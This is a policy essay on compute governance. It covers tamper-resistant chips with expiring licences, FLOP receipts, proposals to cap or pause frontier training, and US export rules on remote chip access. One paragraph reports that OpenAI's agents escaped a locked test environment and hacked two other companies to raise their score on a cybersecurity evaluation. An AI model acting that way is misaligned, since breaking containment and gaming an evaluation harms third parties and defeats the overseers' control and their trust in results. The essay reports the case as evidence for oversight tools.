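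A secure enclosure protects the AI chip, its memory and the secure processor from tampering by the owner. It also contains sensors, such as a conductive mesh whose electrical properties change if someone cuts it. When the sensors detect a break-in, the system erases its secret keys and permanently disables the AI chip. An enclosure that only shows signs of tampering would be enough for proving past behaviour, if inspectors can visit. A licence meant to stop a future run needs one that disables the chip, because otherwise an owner who no longer cared about being caught could open the enclosure and keep computing. The enclosure must also let heat escape, up to 1,200 watts from an Nvidia B200.

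The secure clock that a dated licence requires would sit behind the same sensors, and a battery would keep both running if the owner cut the power. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024) suggests a fail-safe that triggers the self-destruct mechanism when power is lost. This would defeat an attacker who waits for the battery to run down, but an accidental battery failure would also destroy the chip.

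### Receipts for computation

A limit on cluster size is crude, because the owner of 10,000 linked chips may be using them for thousands of small jobs. Petrie and colleagues propose measuring the computation in each job instead. Each secure processor would attach a signed receipt to every intermediate result, such as a portion of a model's weights, stating how much computation went into it. The next processor would add its own chip's work and pass the receipt on. The receipts would trace the run back to the random numbers from which training began, and their sum would be the size of the run. A processor could then reduce them to a statement that a particular model took fewer than a certain number of FLOP, so the regulator would not have to see how the developer trained it.

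Simple addition gives the wrong answer when results travel in circles, as they do constantly in training. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the receipt contains only a total, A adds B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000. The 2024 report left double counting as an open question. Petrie and Aarne solve it by keeping a separate entry for every chip:

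1. The owner switches each chip off and on again, which clears its memory.
2. The chip's interlock creates a new session ID and sets its count to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data, the interlock puts its whole log in front: the ID of every contributing chip, with a FLOP count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new IDs to its own log. If it already has an ID, it keeps the higher count.

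In the example, A already has an entry for its own 2,000 operations, so it adds only B's 1,000 and gets the right total.

Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log for a million chips would be roughly 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant compared with the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. That may be a little optimistic, because the log precedes every message, including small ones. At 100 gigabytes a second, the speed of a modern network controller, it would add about 0.3 milliseconds to each message. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need a log a tenth as long, and intermediate devices could summarise whole groups of chips.

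A complete record of a computation would take up far more space than a count of its total FLOP. Petrie and Aarne estimate that describing every operation would produce 10 kilobytes of data a second per chip, or a gigabyte a second for 100,000 chips, which is too much for each processor to store. A licence that depends only on total FLOP is therefore easier to enforce than one that depends on the type of training.

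A chip might also keep computing while it sends a long message, after the log has been sent. Petrie and Aarne propose that the interlock add a margin to the count in advance and halt the message if the chip exceeds the margin. The margins do not build up from one message to the next, because the receiver keeps only the highest count for each chip.

The log includes everything that could have influenced a result, so it tends to overcount. If an owner starts a new job without restarting the chips, the previous job's operations count towards the new one. The log can also undercount, because it may miss work towards messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at writing synthetic training text. The scheme assumes that each interlock has a reliable count of its own chip's operations, whether from the chip's counters, its code or its power use. If the owner has made those counts too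 low, the total will be too low even when the log's entries are added correctly.

### Raising the limit for one developer

To enforce a limit, the interlock adds up the log before an operation runs and blocks the operation if it would take the total past the chip's ceiling. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an operation that combines results from several other chips. All chips would have the same default ceiling, and trusted owners could obtain licences that raised it on certain devices.

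Suppose the default ceiling is 10²⁵ FLOP and a developer obtains a 30-day licence for 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 named chips. The licence could be a signed file like the one that unlocks a single chip, but with a ceiling and an end date instead of an allowance of clock cycles. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the cluster passes 10²⁵ FLOP after about three days. The licence allows it to continue past that point, where unlicensed chips would have to stop. When the licence expires on day 30, the run has used about 10²⁶ FLOP and is roughly half finished. If the regulator does not renew the licence, the ceiling falls back to 10²⁵ FLOP and the interlocks block the next step of the run. The developer can still use the chips for new jobs below the default ceiling, whereas they would stop altogether if an on-off licence expired.

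Such a rule would need an exception for finished models. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP keeps that count, so running it means processing a result that is already above the default ceiling. If the rule depended only on the count, customers' chips would not run the model, and neither would the developer's once the licence had lapsed. Petrie and colleagues suggest a similar exception for small clusters. A regulator could sign approved workloads, such as running a model known to be safe, and the processors would lift the bandwidth limits for them.

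Preventing an oversized run is harder than proving afterwards that a run stayed within its limit. Prevention requires a program that can judge any workload a developer might devise, whereas developers who only have to prove compliance can arrange their work to make the proof easy. Petrie and Aarne describe a compromise that needs no new hardware, in which the issuer would renew a chip's firmware licence only after auditors had seen evidence about the chip's earlier work.

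With the 6.8-day sample licence from Petrie's firmware design, a cluster of 100,000 chips could perform at most about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent of peak speed before it needed new licences. Such a limit is a fairly attractive fallback for overseeing large developers, but it does not exempt small users, since every chip would need a licence.

### Compute hidden in outside data

Receipts cover only data from other FlexHEG chips. Training text and user messages arrive without receipts, and the results of earlier computation could too. A developer might spend 10²⁶ FLOP on one cluster, save the half-trained model, and load it into a second cluster as "training data" with a count of zero. Petrie and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2024 and thought it could probably be solved if developers kept verifiable records of their data. They also conceded that developers could partly evade size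 limits by building systems from loosely connected modules, which raises the question of whether licences should depend on size.

Petrie and Aarne offer two defences. In the first, the interlock records a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all data that enters. An auditor inspects the data, perhaps by tracing the sources of a random sample, and signs the same hash if the data is of human origin. This would suit a fixed collection of books and web pages. It fits badly with the now common practice of training on text written by other models, since that text is deliberately produced by computation.

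The other defence is a delay on outside data, which the interlock would accept only with proof that it had existed for some time, for example because its hash appeared in a public blockchain months earlier. If chips stopped every workload at 10²⁶ FLOP and outside data had to be three months old, a developer could reach 10²⁷ only by repeatedly restarting from saved results. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take 10 restarts and at least 30 months, but ten runs need only nine restarts, so the delays would total 27 months, plus the time for the runs themselves. They think a delay of a few seconds might be enough against clusters that secretly work in parallel.

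A three-month delay would make a chatbot useless, so small amounts of data would have to enter without delay. Petrie and Aarne would keep a tally of them so that they could not add up to a large amount. The tally might fill up quickly at a popular service. If ten million messages a day arrived at 6 kilobytes each, they would reach 810 gigabytes, the size of a Llama-sized model, in two weeks. The operator would then need a way to show that the messages really came from users, and reading them would seriously intrude on privacy.

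### Prototypes and remaining work

In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, without all the security the full design requires. The flexHEG memo's goal was "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of power use, which could help estimate how hard a chip is working. Such measurements do not show that receipts can pass between thousands of chips or that an interlock can stop a run at the right moment, and the FLOP-counting scheme is a sketch.

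In an April 2026 review of the field, Ansari puts FlexHEG among the mechanisms that still require research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. He adds that published work has not addressed how much performance would be lost by passing all of a chip's traffic through the secure processor. This is slightly unfair to Petrie and Aarne, who do estimate the overhead of encryption, but their estimate is rough, and a measurement on a working cluster is still needed.

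Petrie and Aarne think an outside group could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the separate projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. Deployment could follow in two to four years if the parts fit easily into existing machines. Otherwise, it would have to wait for chip designers to build them in. To learn which is more likely, they recommend investigating how often data centres need to open their machines for repairs, and exactly when a chip changes the contents of its memory.

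## The case for expiring licences as a brake on frontier AI

People who want expiring licences as a brake on frontier AI fear that a single training run could produce a system that nobody can control. Most of them have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI that is much more capable than people at every kind of mental work. They want governments to be able to stop such a run before it finishes, and they want it to stop even if governments hesitate. Their argument has five premises:

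1. Dangerous capabilities may appear suddenly, and tests may miss them.
2. Creating or running a dangerous system takes a very large amount of compute.
3. Punishing the developer afterwards may come too late.
4. A chip that stops by default will stop even if nobody can reach it.
5. Rival companies and countries will accept limits only if the limits bind everyone.

Proponents conclude that large-scale AI computing should require a licence that expires unless renewed, and that the leading countries should adopt this rule together.

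### The argument for a default stop

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* contrasts AI with aviation, where engineers can calculate risks from a long record of accidents and known faults. Advanced AI has no such record, and an evaluation can find only the dangers its designers thought to test for. The paper therefore ties its rule to compute, which an authority can estimate before a run begins. Evaluations supplement this rule. If they show that a new model matches the previous best with less compute, the authority can lower the threshold.

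*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI capabilities could jump suddenly. Once AI systems can do AI research themselves, they might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Some independent experts give median dates between 2028 and 2033 for the start of that process.

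This is a forecast, and a sudden jump would also be a problem for the licensing authority, because it wouldn't know which licence to withhold if nobody could tell in advance which run would be dangerous. Supporters can fairly answer that the developer should have to show that the next stage is safe, and that the authority should refuse the licence if the developer can't. But the scheme would then depend on how well the authority judges the developer's evidence.

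The premise about compute is easiest to find in the work of Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised until March 2025), Aguirre wants to prevent both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he points out that the only known way to make powerful general AI is through massive computations. These are so difficult and expensive that, in a sense, "not doing them is easy", but he adds that companies and countries are under great pressure to do them anyway.

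*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* compares a chip licence to employers withholding income tax before workers receive their wages, and punishment to the tax office collecting arrears later. Collecting arrears works because the taxpayer and the tax office both still exist the following year. Supporters of licences doubt that the offender and the enforcer would both still exist after a loss of control over superintelligence.

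Aguirre applies the argument to a model's training rather than its release. A developer that has spent a fortune on a system will be under enormous pressure to use it, and somebody may leak or steal it before release. "Developing systems and then deciding whether they are deeply unsafe is a dangerous road," he writes. If he is right, a check before release comes too late, and the authority needs a way to stop the training run.

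Chips that stop by default when their licences expire provide a brake without requiring the authority to find them. Petrie designed his firmware lock for export controls, to make stolen or smuggled chips useless, but it would also stop a hidden training run. This holds only for chips that have a working lock, which is a demanding condition.

Supporters look beyond national law mainly because they expect rivals to continue if one country stops. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, argues in *Building the Pause Button* that no country will stop alone, because a country that neglects safety keeps the benefits of speed while spreading the risk over the whole world. Scher and colleagues write that "if only cautious actors stop, other parties will continue the march toward superintelligence." They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before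 the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before the next competitor reached the same point.

Chip licences could help rival governments share control of AI chips. Aguirre suggests that a chip could require signed permission from several authorities, for example any three out of five. No government could then keep its own chips running against the wishes of the rest. But three governments could also switch off the chips of the other two, so each would have to trust the others not to do this.

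The case for making licences expire rests mostly on chips that inspectors cannot reach and officials who might fail to act in time. The danger of a sudden, irreversible mistake is a reason to prevent certain computing runs rather than punish them afterwards, and competition is a reason to do so internationally. Neither is a reason for licences to expire, because an authority with inspectors in every large data centre could prevent a run with an ordinary ban.

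### Quotas, caps and continuous licences

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* came out of a 2025 research project at AI Safety Camp, and one of its eight authors, Joep Meindertsma, belongs to PauseAI. The paper aims to make dangerous development "not only illegal but logistically and technically infeasible". A national regulator or treaty body would set the FLOP quota in each chip's licence, and could refuse to renew it because of the current level of risk, the applicant's legal status or a breach of safety rules. The paper does not settle on a threshold, but notes that regulatory proposals often cite 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster.

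A per-chip quota is a clumsy way to limit a whole run. If each chip had a quota of 10²¹ FLOP, about a month's work, ten thousand chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP between renewals, and a hundred thousand could perform 10²⁶. To hold the larger cluster to 10²⁵, the authority would have to cut the quota to 10²⁰ FLOP, about three days' work. A hospital with eight chips would then also have to renew about every three days, unless it got special terms. A developer could also split a large run into small ones, which the paper suggests countering with limits on cluster size or a central licence server.

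The paper adds that the authority could approve renewals automatically under normal conditions. This would spare most users the paperwork, but it would undermine much of the argument for a default stop. If a server renews every licence until an official intervenes, a slow or divided authority lets the run continue, just as it would with an ordinary permit. The official still has one advantage, because refusing the next licence stops chips that an order might not reach.

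PauseAI asks governments to design suitable firmware, compel chip designers to adopt it, locate existing chips, and put one authority in charge of issuing licences and managing the cryptographic keys. The last request is hard to reconcile with PauseAI's account of the race, because rivals that will not pause alone are also unlikely to hand the keys to a body they don't control.

Aguirre proposes both a ban and a licence. He would prohibit any AI output that took more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total to produce, including training, and any system that ran faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. When he set the training cap, no existing model had reached it. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier examples would reach it in about 290 days. He thinks the two caps together could probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence. The speed cap matters because a training cap alone would let a developer run a finished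 model on as many chips as it could buy.

Below those caps, permission would come in instalments. The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* describe a rule for fast-linked clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is about 1,000 H100s by Aguirre's rough estimate. Such a cluster would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive readings from the hardware and requests to perform more computation. By default, the governor would be the company that sold the chips. If the instalments were small, the developer would have to renew almost continuously, and the governor could stop a training run or turn off a finished model by withholding the next instalment.

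Aguirre would also have regulators license the models themselves, according to how many of his three properties they have:

- A model that is strong in only one of autonomy, generality and intelligence could go into training without any permission.
- For a model strong in two, the developer would register with a national authority before training, and would need approval of a safety case (a documented argument that the risk of major harm is below a set level) before deployment.
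- For a model strong in all three, the authority would have to approve a safety and security plan before training began. Deployment would require a stronger safety case and a shutdown switch that nobody could remove.
- Neither kind of licence would allow a developer to exceed the compute caps. Only an international agreement could lift them.

A developer could therefore be allowed to use its chips but not to train a particular model on them. Requiring both permissions is more complicated than a single compute licence, but it addresses a weakness in relying on compute alone. Aguirre himself calls a compute limit a blunt tool, because compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

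The caps also depend on an unusually broad way of counting computation. Aguirre would include every computation that could have affected a model's output, much as the FlexHEG receipts do. The total for a small model that learned by imitating a large one would therefore include the large model's total. But he leaves out trial models that a person has looked at and discarded, and he stops tracing back where a person has significantly changed the data. A developer might exploit the exemption for trials by training many versions, each with a large amount of computation, then keeping the best and reporting only the computation used for that one.

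He would introduce all this in stages. The US government would first ask companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and would tell other countries that it might lift the pause if they did not follow. Within about a year it would require developers to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and chipmakers to build in the permission system. An agreement with China and other chipmaking countries would then create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and chips would eventually report their use to it directly. Including the threat to lift the first pause is realistic, since the United States will not hold back indefinitely for countries that refuse to join.

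Aguirre acknowledges several drawbacks. As chips get faster, the rules will cover smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps single processors. Algorithms will also improve, and he cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier AI followed that trend, a fixed cap would allow ten times as much capability-adjusted compute after two and a half years. He expects objections over privacy, and concedes that within a country the scheme looks a lot like nationalising computation. He would still prefer that to governments merging with AI companies and nationalising the most powerful AI itself.

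Van Beek (2025) makes the most direct request to a government in *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, which he submitted to the White House in March 2025 as head of government affairs at the Future of Life Institute. He asks for an executive order instructing the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, to run "continuous affirmative licensing" for clusters of advanced chips above a computational threshold, which he does not specify. Authorised servers would regularly send renewal signals. A chip would disable itself if the signals failed or if it detected that it was outside an approved area. He compares the arrangement to a dead-man's switch.

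But Van Beek makes this request in a section about keeping American AI away from adversaries. The licence would cover chips that power models under export control. Location is the only condition he spells out, and he doesn't tie renewal to whether the next training run is safe. To prevent a loss of control, he instead asks for a moratorium on AI systems that could escape human control and for off-switches that halt an advanced system when it behaves dangerously. His submission is good evidence that the mechanism has backers in Washington, but weaker evidence that they want to use it to slow frontier AI.

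The proposals also come from a small group. Aguirre and Van Beek both represent the Future of Life Institute, and PauseAI's page and the pause-button paper came out of the same project.

### A ban instead of permits

Scher and colleagues share the fear behind these schemes but propose stricter limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risk of human extinction from AI. Under their draft agreement of November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

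The coalition would rely on intelligence and police agencies to locate existing chips through sales records, power consumption, informers and inspections, and to track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inside the facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones.

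The limit of 16 chips fits the thresholds quite well. At 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, 16 chips need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so a single hidden cluster of that size could not realistically break the ban. But it could pass 10²² FLOP in 18 days, so some runs in the monitored band would go undetected.

These thresholds are far lower than Aguirre's. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so their ban would cover new training runs smaller than some already completed. They chose a low figure because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and setting the threshold too high could be disastrous. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, since developers could otherwise keep improving their models without more compute.

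| Proposal | What needs permission | What it prohibits |
|---|---|---|
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Further use of a chip after it has spent its FLOP quota | Training above a threshold during a pause |
| Aguirre | Use of clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s; models in the higher risk tiers | More than 10²⁷ FLOP in total, or running above 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Van Beek | Use of advanced chip clusters above an unspecified threshold | Developing AI that could escape human control |
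| Scher and colleagues | Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and some AI research |

Scher and colleagues reject government licensing, among other alternatives, because "nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values," which they say includes regulators and international standards bodies. Aligning an AI system means making it pursue the goals that people intend. A licensing authority has to distinguish safe applications from unsafe ones. If nobody can do that for superintelligence, no safety case can justify approval, and reviewing applications serves no useful purpose.

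Aguirre could reply that such an office would refuse every application, with the same result as a ban. In principle that is true, and his own caps are a ban until governments agree to lift them. But the two systems differ when officials are mistaken or under pressure. A licensing office can quickly approve a dangerous run if its safety case looks convincing. To allow the same run under the draft agreement, the coalition would have to change the threshold, which would be harder because its most important members are rivals with little trust in one another.

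A ban is also easier for those rivals to check. Under a ban, any run of 10²⁵ FLOP that an inspector finds is a violation. Under a permit system, the inspector would also have to know whether a permit existed, and the other side might dispute the issuer's grounds for granting it. Aguirre similarly says that limits between countries should be hard and as unambiguous as possible.

The draft agreement uses permits for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, where the coalition mainly has to confirm that a run is as small as the developer claims. Scher and colleagues would also have the coalition develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips, because finer control would permit more safe uses with fewer inspections. An expiring digital licence could provide that control, for instance by unlocking a chip for a month to run approved models. The lock would then help enforce the ban on larger runs, and nobody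 could apply for permission to exceed the threshold.

This approach has serious drawbacks, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge. The halt could last for decades, during which people would go without the benefits of better AI. The United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and the agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. Scher and colleagues also accept that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technology, and that governments do not yet have the political will for this one. The ban is worth these drawbacks if the chance of extinction is anywhere near the 10 per cent they use as an example. A reader who thinks the risk is a thousand times smaller will probably find the ban disproportionate, and may not want the licence either.

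### The 2026 calls to pace development

On 28 July 2026, people inside the leading AI companies also asked for a brake, in a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A few days later, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

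In the central request, which Willison quotes, the signatories ask Washington to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. An expiring licence would be one such tool, but so would inspections of data centres or meters that report a chip's use without stopping it. The request does not mention compute licences, so it would be wrong to count the signatories as supporters of licensing. They also asked for the ability to slow down, whereas PauseAI thinks the time to pause has already come.

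They do lend support to the premise about rivals. Many of them could slow their own company's work, yet they asked governments for an international effort because they were concerned about what Willison summarises as intense competitive pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position similarly.

A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training. He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare.

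The incident supports a brake, because a developer lost control of its systems in a test it had designed to contain them. It gives less support to licensing training runs, because the agents did the damage while they were running, and a licence that covered only training would not have applied to them. Aguirre's instalments would have covered the agents if their cluster was large enough, but a governor would have had to notice the problem before approving the next instalment. OpenAI stopped its training without any lock on its chips, though a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it likes.

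## The case for licensing buyers, cloud customers and developers by law

A government can license chip buyers, cloud customers and developers without changing any chips. Officials can ask who a customer is and what the chips are for, which is information a meter cannot provide. A legal licence can also cover chips already in use, and an applicant that is wrongly refused can keep running its existing machines while it contests the decision. The main weakness is that somebody has to notice a violation and be able to act on it. Supporters might therefore accept a lock on the chip for the narrow purpose of making stolen or smuggled chips useless.

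The United States already licenses access to AI chips through its export controls. These rules target rival countries, not dangerous training runs, but they are the best evidence of how licensing by law works in practice.

### The November 2026 rule

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were for a company headquartered in China. The rule was less clear about renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could apparently still rent them abroad, while Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide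 at the start of 2024. He attributed much of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

BIS tried to close this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule's text refers to "Super Intelligence" chips only because a presidential order replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

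Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. This partly corrects for chips doing different kinds of arithmetic at different speeds. For example, the A100's 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and its 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second both come to 4,992 units. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, converts the threshold to about 750 H100s, which implies 16,000 units per chip.

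If each chip ran at 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 750 chips would need nearly 13 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. The threshold is therefore far below the scale of frontier training. It makes more sense as a limit on running advanced models, which BIS also wants to prevent.

The threshold applies to one data centre or to a group of "linked" ones, which share work as if they were a single facility. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 chips at each of ten unrelated data centres. Each centre is below the threshold, but the developer has 7,000 chips in total, enough to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 41 days if it could connect them well. Connecting them might make the centres count as linked, but each operator might know only about the 700 chips it rents out.

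The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the exemption covers systems used only to rank, filter or suggest content, and excludes any that generate new content. A chip that only counts operations could not distinguish the two kinds of system, because both rely heavily on the same arithmetic. BIS can distinguish them by asking, but only if the reports it receives are true.

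### Chips already abroad

The rule also applies to chips that left the United States before it existed. If a data centre that served local customers begins to supply a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that installed chips can therefore need a licence without moving. A digital licence could cover those chips only if their owners installed new firmware, which many would have no reason to do.

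BIS may not have the legal power to do this. WilmerHale notes that the agency had advised that selling computing capacity was outside its export rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to cloud services, which Congress has not passed. That support suggests BIS does not already have the authority.

BIS also claims that some of these arrangements were illegal all along. It reads the 2023 wording as already covering chips bought for a data centre where a restricted company remotely used more than half of the computing. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Companies that relied on the agency's earlier advice about cloud services have reason to feel aggrieved. A rule in firmware would at least be definite, whereas the meaning of a legal rule can be disputed for years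 after people have built data centres around it.

The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high there. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS. WilmerHale says the supplier must do so monthly. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) estimates that about 40 countries already required such licences.

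The restriction on renting still applies to American buyers. An American company that operates a data centre in Malaysia can receive chips without a destination licence, but it needs permission to supply a Chinese customer above the threshold.

### How long permission lasts

Under the rule, data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to restricted companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The 90-day period does not set how long a licence lasts.

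Accounts differ slightly on what happens without a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the licence as a condition of continuing the service. In the rule itself, the alternative is to "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like a threat to the operator's next shipment than an order to disconnect its customers. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would waive.

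BIS's general licensing regulations set the usual term of an export licence at four years. BIS can specify another term on the licence, and can extend the term for reasons such as a multi-year project. Emergency licences expire by the end of the month following issue. The November rule does not amend this part of the regulations, so four years is presumably the default for the new licences too.

A four-year licence lasts long enough for twelve consecutive training runs of 116 days, so its expiry would hardly ever stop a dangerous run at the right moment. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice. If officials decide to act, this is faster than waiting for even a 30-day licence to expire.

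An export licence also permits a transaction. It states the quantity and value of the goods, and once it expires the supplier can ship no more of them, but the chips already delivered continue to work. Permission for a data centre to serve a particular customer is closer to a licence to compute, because it covers an ongoing service. BIS could limit that permission to 90 days by setting an earlier expiry date. If BIS has the authority it claims, the United States could therefore have a form of expiring compute licence for some foreign customers without new hardware.

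With short licences, the regulator would need many more staff or very quick reviews. A data centre with a 90-day licence would apply 16 times in four years, compared with once for a four-year licence. Automatic renewal would remove that burden, but computing would then no longer stop by default if the regulator took no action.

### Licensing by country and by cluster size

The November rule is narrower than the scheme it replaced. In October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* let operators of vetted data centres receive advanced chips under a standing permission instead of a separate licence for each export. Three months later, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended licensing to nearly the whole world.

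Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains the rule's three tiers. Companies from the United States and 18 allies would have had almost unrestricted access to chips, and companies from arms-embargoed countries almost none. The middle tier contained most countries, including some members of NATO and the European Union, as well as Israel and Singapore. A company there could have received a limited quantity of chips each year without a licence. It would have needed a licence for more, and BIS would have presumed in favour of granting one until the country had used up its allocation, and against it afterwards.

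| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule: chips for one company in the middle tier, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Diffusion Rule: favourable review of licences for one middle-tier country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,000 |
| November 2026 rule: computing that a data centre or linked group supplies to restricted companies | 12 million | 750 |

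WilmerHale calls the November threshold notably low because it is less than half the annual allowance in the Diffusion Rule. The comparison is rather loose, since the old allowance covered chips for a company's own use in most of the world, while the new threshold covers only computing for companies from restricted countries.

The Diffusion Rule had a separate route for vetted operators. An operator from an allied country could place no more than a quarter of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. American operators had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Operators from the middle tier could apply for larger allocations. BIS set these to keep the operators' clusters about 12 months behind the size needed for the most advanced models.

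This was an attempt to control where frontier training could happen by regulating purchases alone. It could not limit the size of a particular training run. A developer that obtained a country's whole allocation of 49,000 chips could have performed 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. The rule did require a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least that much compute, but that requirement would have applied only after the training was over.

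SIA (2025), the US chip industry's trade association, objected that the rule required licences worldwide for mainstream products, regardless of cluster size. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS announced in May 2025 it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rescission also removed the authorisation for vetted data centres.

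In between, the Commerce Department considered a draft from March 2026 that was closer to the proposals for licensing by size, with tiers at 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips. Small buyers would have had to use software that prevented them from clustering their chips. This resembles the small unlicensed cluster in the FlexHEG proposals, but the limit would have been a condition of sale rather than a property of the hardware. Its effectiveness would have depended on how well the software resisted tampering by the buyer, who controls the machine it runs on. BIS did not carry the tiers into the November rule, which has a single threshold for computing supplied to restricted companies.

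American policy on who may have these chips therefore changed direction several times in about two years. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. Supporters of ordinary law can point out that a bad rule did not last, but anyone relying on such rules to restrain frontier AI should worry that BIS never enforced its most ambitious one, which it published in January 2025.

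### Checking cloud customers

When chips are rented, the cloud provider is well placed to check the customer's legal licence. Egan and Heim set out the general approach in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), which borrows from the rules requiring banks to identify their customers. Above a compute threshold, the provider would identify the customer, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government.

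A cloud provider can estimate the size of a customer's work without reading its code or data, because the provider already records how many chips the customer uses and for how long. A chip with a maximum speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running at 40 per cent of that speed, performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes roughly 69 million chip-hours.

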